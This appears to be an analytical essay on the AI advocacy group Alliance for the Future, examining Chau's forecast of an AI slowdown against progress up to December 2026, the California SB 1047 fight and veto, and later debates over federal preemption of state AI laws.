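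Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has followed scaling for years, made a related objection in November 2024, though he was answering the economist Scott Sumner and did not mention Chau. In Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, Sumner compared a model to a student who has absorbed ten good economics books and would not even double their knowledge by reading another hundred. Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished "right from the start" and that developers had used the measured rate to plan their models. News of diminishing returns should therefore not change anyone's forecast. Gwern explains in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that the phrase is informative only if it means that models are doing worse than the known power laws predict.

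Gwern also discussed the supply of data, the subject of Chau's missing third part, and disputed the claim, made since about 2020, that developers had used up all the available text. The published models had trained on a few million books, while Google had scanned closer to a few hundred million. Developers could also license newspaper archives, pay graduate students to write, and use their existing models to sort or produce new material. More computing power would let a model learn more from each text. Data would cost more, but developers who wanted it badly enough would find it.

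### The restatement after DeepSeek

The forecast looked strongest at the end of 2024. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's next large model fell short of the company's hopes, and that three leading developers were getting less than they expected from very expensive training. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2024), accepted this "in a very narrow sense", in that larger models were gaining less on difficult tests than their predecessors had. But developers had also found that a trained model does better when it uses more computing power on a question, as OpenAI's o3 did, and Clark thought progress might even have sped up.

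Chau restated his view on Khan's podcast in late January 2025. He argued that scaling had started to hit diminishing returns, and he doubted that AI would keep gaining power purely because companies put more resources into the same methods. This is easier to defend than his 2023 claim because it allows for progress by other means, but it also allows for the fast progress that safety advocates fear.

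The same episode covered DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable new model had just alarmed investors. DeepSeek's success counted against a general forecast of slowdown, since the company had come close to the best American models with less hardware. *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by SemiAnalysis, the firm behind Chau's cost figures, said that a month earlier people had been claiming the scaling laws were broken, which it called a myth, and that now the worry was that algorithms were improving too fast.

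### The record to December 2026

AI progress has not slowed since Chau wrote. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of about 8 points a year before 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. A point on the index has no fixed practical meaning, so models did not necessarily become more useful at exactly these rates. But the pace rose, when a general slowdown should have lowered it.

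Results in mathematics are easier to interpret because they don't depend on a scale chosen by a test-maker. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Regardless of who deserves the credit, GPT-4 could not produce such results, and Chau had advised economists to assume that AI would stay relatively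 close to its 2023 abilities.

Chau's hardware argument has held up better than his conclusion. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so these models used at most about five times as much. Chau was right that developers could not keep multiplying the size of their training runs at the old rate. He was wrong to expect algorithmic progress to slow as well, a claim he had left for the part that never appeared.

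Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that costs $30 billion today would cost about $140 million in three years, even if chips did not improve. Better algorithms could therefore remove the price barrier in Chau's article. Hardware still matters, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

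### Physical limits and danger

The prediction of an early slowdown has failed, but AI progress must still level off at some point. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts this even while considering an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. It adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches physical limits.

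Epoch AI has made the kind of calculation that Chau's subtitle promised. When a developer spreads training over more chips, the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this becomes a serious constraint at about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly 200 times the 10^26 that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. A harder "latency wall" follows at 2 × 10^31, because some steps must wait for others and signals take time to travel. Developers might get past both limits by processing far more examples between updates to the model. Electricity, chip production or data could run short sooner, and Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examines all three alongside latency. None of these calculations covers the gains that better algorithms could bring with a fixed amount of computing power.

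It will also be years before anyone can score Chau's figure of less than 5% by 2043, and a model that proves theorems may still be unable to do most paid work. But he derived the figure from a predicted slowdown that did not happen, so anyone who accepted it for his reasons should now raise it.

The measurements also don't show whether capable systems are dangerous. A model needs considerable ability to cause a catastrophe, but whether it would do so depends on its goals, who uses it and how well its developers can control it. Chau had little need to address those questions while he could expect AI to stay near GPT-4's level. To argue for calm without that expectation, he has to show that much stronger systems will be safe or easy to control, and his complaint about bad analogies doesn't show this.

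## The campaigns on SB 1047 and federal preemption

AFTF's first large campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. Contrary to Chau's forecast, the bill's supporters thought that AI models might be able to cause disasters within a few years, and they wanted developers to check for this before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. AFTF has since asked Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules.

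### The bill's duties and penalties

The amended text of August 2024, available as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (adjusted its weights by training it on more data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

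Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets and sensitive details removed. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. Developers would have judged their own models without needing a licence, and the attorney general could have challenged them in court.

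Wiener softened the bill in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties from a developer only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the limit on early lawsuits, which Anthropic had requested, significantly reduced the bill's protection.

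SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap.

### Chau's charges and the sponsors' replies

Chau responded to the amendments in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in his newsletter, From the New World. He accepted that the bill had improved, but said it would still fine researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". Hardly any individual or small company could have met the thresholds. The smallest firm at risk would have spent just over $10 million on fine-tuning, and its first penalty could have reached about $1 million if courts counted only its own computing. Damages after a disaster might have ruined such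 a firm. But as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, people harmed by a model can already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary liability law.

Chau also said that the sponsors had abolished the bill's planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, "in name only", by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. He was right that the division's most important powers survived, but wrong about the renaming, because the earlier draft already included the board as the body overseeing the division. An existing state agency would set the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors, all subject to approval by the board, which would grow from five members to nine.

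His third charge was that the bill was a product of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries at the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor. The centre did receive funding from Open Philanthropy, as Goldman noted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, Wiener complained that opponents dismissed its supporters as "doomers". He said the bill dealt with novel pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks, whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios.

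Some of Chau's earlier complaints had more force against the spring draft. In From the New World, he objected that the draft also covered models below the computing threshold if they performed as well as those above it, which could catch an efficient startup. He added that falling computing costs would bring more companies under the bill every year. By July the bill applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million, which answered both points. He had also imagined a case in which the developer of a harmless AI that writes introductory emails might be liable if a criminal added a link to malware. The final text excluded harm from a model combined with other software unless the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it.

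His argument was weaker when he claimed that the draft would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, which does not include a wrong prediction made in good faith. Brookings agreed, and noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often.

### A startup that adapts an open model

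To illustrate the dispute over open-weight models, suppose a company spends $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A startup then spends $5 million adapting the model to answer medical questions.

The startup would have no duties as a developer under SB 1047, because it spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Calvin noted that no agency could change that threshold. The company that trained the model also wouldn't need to be able to shut down the startup's copy, since the company no longer controls that copy.

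But that company would have to consider people like the startup before publishing its model. Its safety plan would have to explain how it tested the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The company could be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and its model materially enabled an attack by a terrorist who had removed the safeguards and used the model to develop a weapon. It would not be liable if an ordinary person could have found the same information elsewhere.

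The bill could therefore have discouraged the original release, leaving the startup with no model to adapt. Brookings, which defended the bill against many of its critics, conceded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. Determined users could remove the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* predicted that the bill would phase out open models near the frontier.

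The bill's effect on the publishing of models would have depended on what the models could do. Developers could have kept publishing models that gave no serious help with weapons, and in July 2024 Wiener said that no publicly released model had yet reached the computing threshold. In From the New World after the veto, Chau compared the bill to punishing a carmaker because somebody mounted a machine gun on a car. The comparison works if the user adds the dangerous ability, for instance by training the model on classified data, but not if the developer's model already had the ability and the user only removed the safeguards.

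### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to a threshold based on cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

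AFTF shared Newsom's wish for rules based on evidence and on how people use AI, but not his view of the state's role. Newsom rejected the claim that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified. His complaint about small models is also an argument for regulating more developers, which AFTF would have opposed even more strongly.

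Later events have supported that complaint. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 as written would have missed them. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Senator Scott Wiener found the veto message contradictory, saying in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

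There is little evidence that AFTF influenced the decision. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists it among the bill's opponents, and both Chau and Verdon signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter with 228 signatories. But much larger bodies also opposed the bill. Kohler's (2024) survey of the opposition, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, names the large AI firms, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, but does not mention AFTF. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the supporters' side, discusses Pelosi and Andreessen Horowitz. Newsom did not credit any campaign in his message.

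### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ban on state AI regulation. On 28 May Metzger wrote to the Senate's party leaders and the two senior members of its commerce committee, asking them to keep the ban. Alliance for the Future said that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states, and that companies risked facing conflicting rules everywhere. It described the ban as a temporary measure that would stop new AI-specific laws from taking effect but leave states free to enforce existing laws that apply whatever tool is used.

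That description is misleading. The House text barred states for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws they had already passed. It would have applied to Utah's rule that generative AI must disclose what it is and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, both of which Kohler had described the year before. The ban was temporary only in that it had an end date, and it would have lasted about four times as long as ChatGPT had then existed.

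The text also defined automated decision systems to include software based on "statistical modeling" and "data analytics". AFTF's manifesto had warned against loose definitions of AI, but the group endorsed this one, which would have stopped states from regulating many ordinary scoring programs.

The House exempted requirements under "generally applicable" laws, but only if they treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. A law against fraud would almost certainly have survived, but it is less clear what would have happened to privacy laws. More than a dozen states have passed comprehensive ones since 2018, and according to Kohler many of them put extra duties on automated decisions. A court might have struck down those parts and kept the rest. Judges would also have had to decide which systems are comparable to a teenager's companion chatbot. States could have spent much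 of the ten years finding out which of their laws still applied.

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, urged Congress to reject the ban. Critics also doubted that Congress would pass federal rules to replace state ones. Wiener had told Lofgren in 2024 that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. AFTF said a pause would give Congress "breathing room" to write national standards. But a ten-year ban would also remove much of the pressure to write them, because companies that face no state rules have less reason to want federal ones.

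AFTF's concern about conflicting rules is reasonable, but the number of pending bills overstates the risk. California's legislature began its 2024 session with over 50 AI bills, according to Wiener, and Newsom signed 17 that September, by Chau's count.

Senators tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and exempting laws on subjects such as child safety, provided the laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics thought this condition could cancel the exemptions. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

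Alliance for the Future (AFTF) called the vote "a serious loss for American innovation". It argued that the ban would have preserved general laws on safety, privacy and child welfare, and that small firms, unlike large ones, could not comply with fifty sets of rules. The second argument is weaker against laws that exempt small firms, as SB 1047 would have done. AFTF also praised South Korea for its coherent national strategy, although it opposes developer-level regulation and South Korea had recently passed a national AI law that puts duties on developers, including risk management for the largest models.

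### Asking for a national standard

AFTF changed its approach that autumn. On 15 September it answered a federal request for examples of state laws that harm the national economy. *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* (2025) named two California laws. SB 942 requires providers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to offer a free tool for detecting their output and to mark that output with a record of where it came from. SB 1001 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

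AFTF argued that companies would not build a separate product for California, so the state's rules would in effect bind the whole country. This is often true, since California is too large a market to leave. But AFTF overstated the reach of SB 942 when it said the law covers any provider whose system is accessed in the state. The law covers only systems with more than a million monthly users.

SB 1001 is an awkward target for AFTF because it comes close to the use-based regulation that the group recommends. It applies only to people who use a bot to deceive, and does not restrict how anyone builds one. AFTF said the law was perhaps well intentioned but could discourage legitimate customer service and political outreach. That might be a fair complaint, but companies could make the same one about an identically worded federal rule.

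AFTF wanted the Federal Trade Commission, working with other agencies, to set a national baseline for AI provenance and disclosure that would override inconsistent state requirements, rather than simply cancel these laws. But its 2024 manifesto had rejected the regulation of AI as a category, and a provenance standard regulates AI specifically. It would require providers to build certain features into their products before any harm had occurred.

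The shift may be partly tactical, since it is easier to ask for one set of rules than for none after a 99 to 1 defeat. In the same filing, AFTF also doubted that tools for detecting AI content could be made practical, but it did not explain how a federal standard would avoid the problem. The commission, like any federal agency, would also need authority from Congress to override state laws.

AFTF's tone remained moderate when it joined the January 2026 coalition letter led by Americans for Prosperity. Its post *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* said the question was how to govern AI, not whether to. The post asked for a short pause on "certain" state laws, so that early rules would not become national standards before Congress had considered the matter. This request was much narrower than the ban AFTF had supported in May 2025, though the post did not specify the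 length of the pause or the laws it would cover.

### State and federal control since 2025

California meanwhile passed a successor to SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, and Wiener based a weaker bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI and business groups opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

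SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not require annual audits or ban unreasonably risky releases, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. AFTF did not mention the bill in its filing two weeks earlier, although it was the direct successor to SB 1047, which Chau had fought. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that White House officials saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws.

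By then AFTF had a far richer ally in Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Like AFTF, it wants a single national framework for AI, and it can spend heavily against candidates who disagree. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. If Congress overrides state laws, it will be hard to show that AFTF's published letters and comments made the difference.

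In 2026 the federal government took more control over AI models than California had proposed. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

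AFTF was founded to resist this kind of control, which came from the federal government, the level of government AFTF wanted in charge. Under SB 1047, a developer would have judged its own model against published duties and could have defended its decision in court. In early November 2026, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework.

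Congress appears not to have passed a preemption law by early December 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption will probably require support from Democrats, who won the November midterms. A law that overrides only state laws would leave the federal controls in place.
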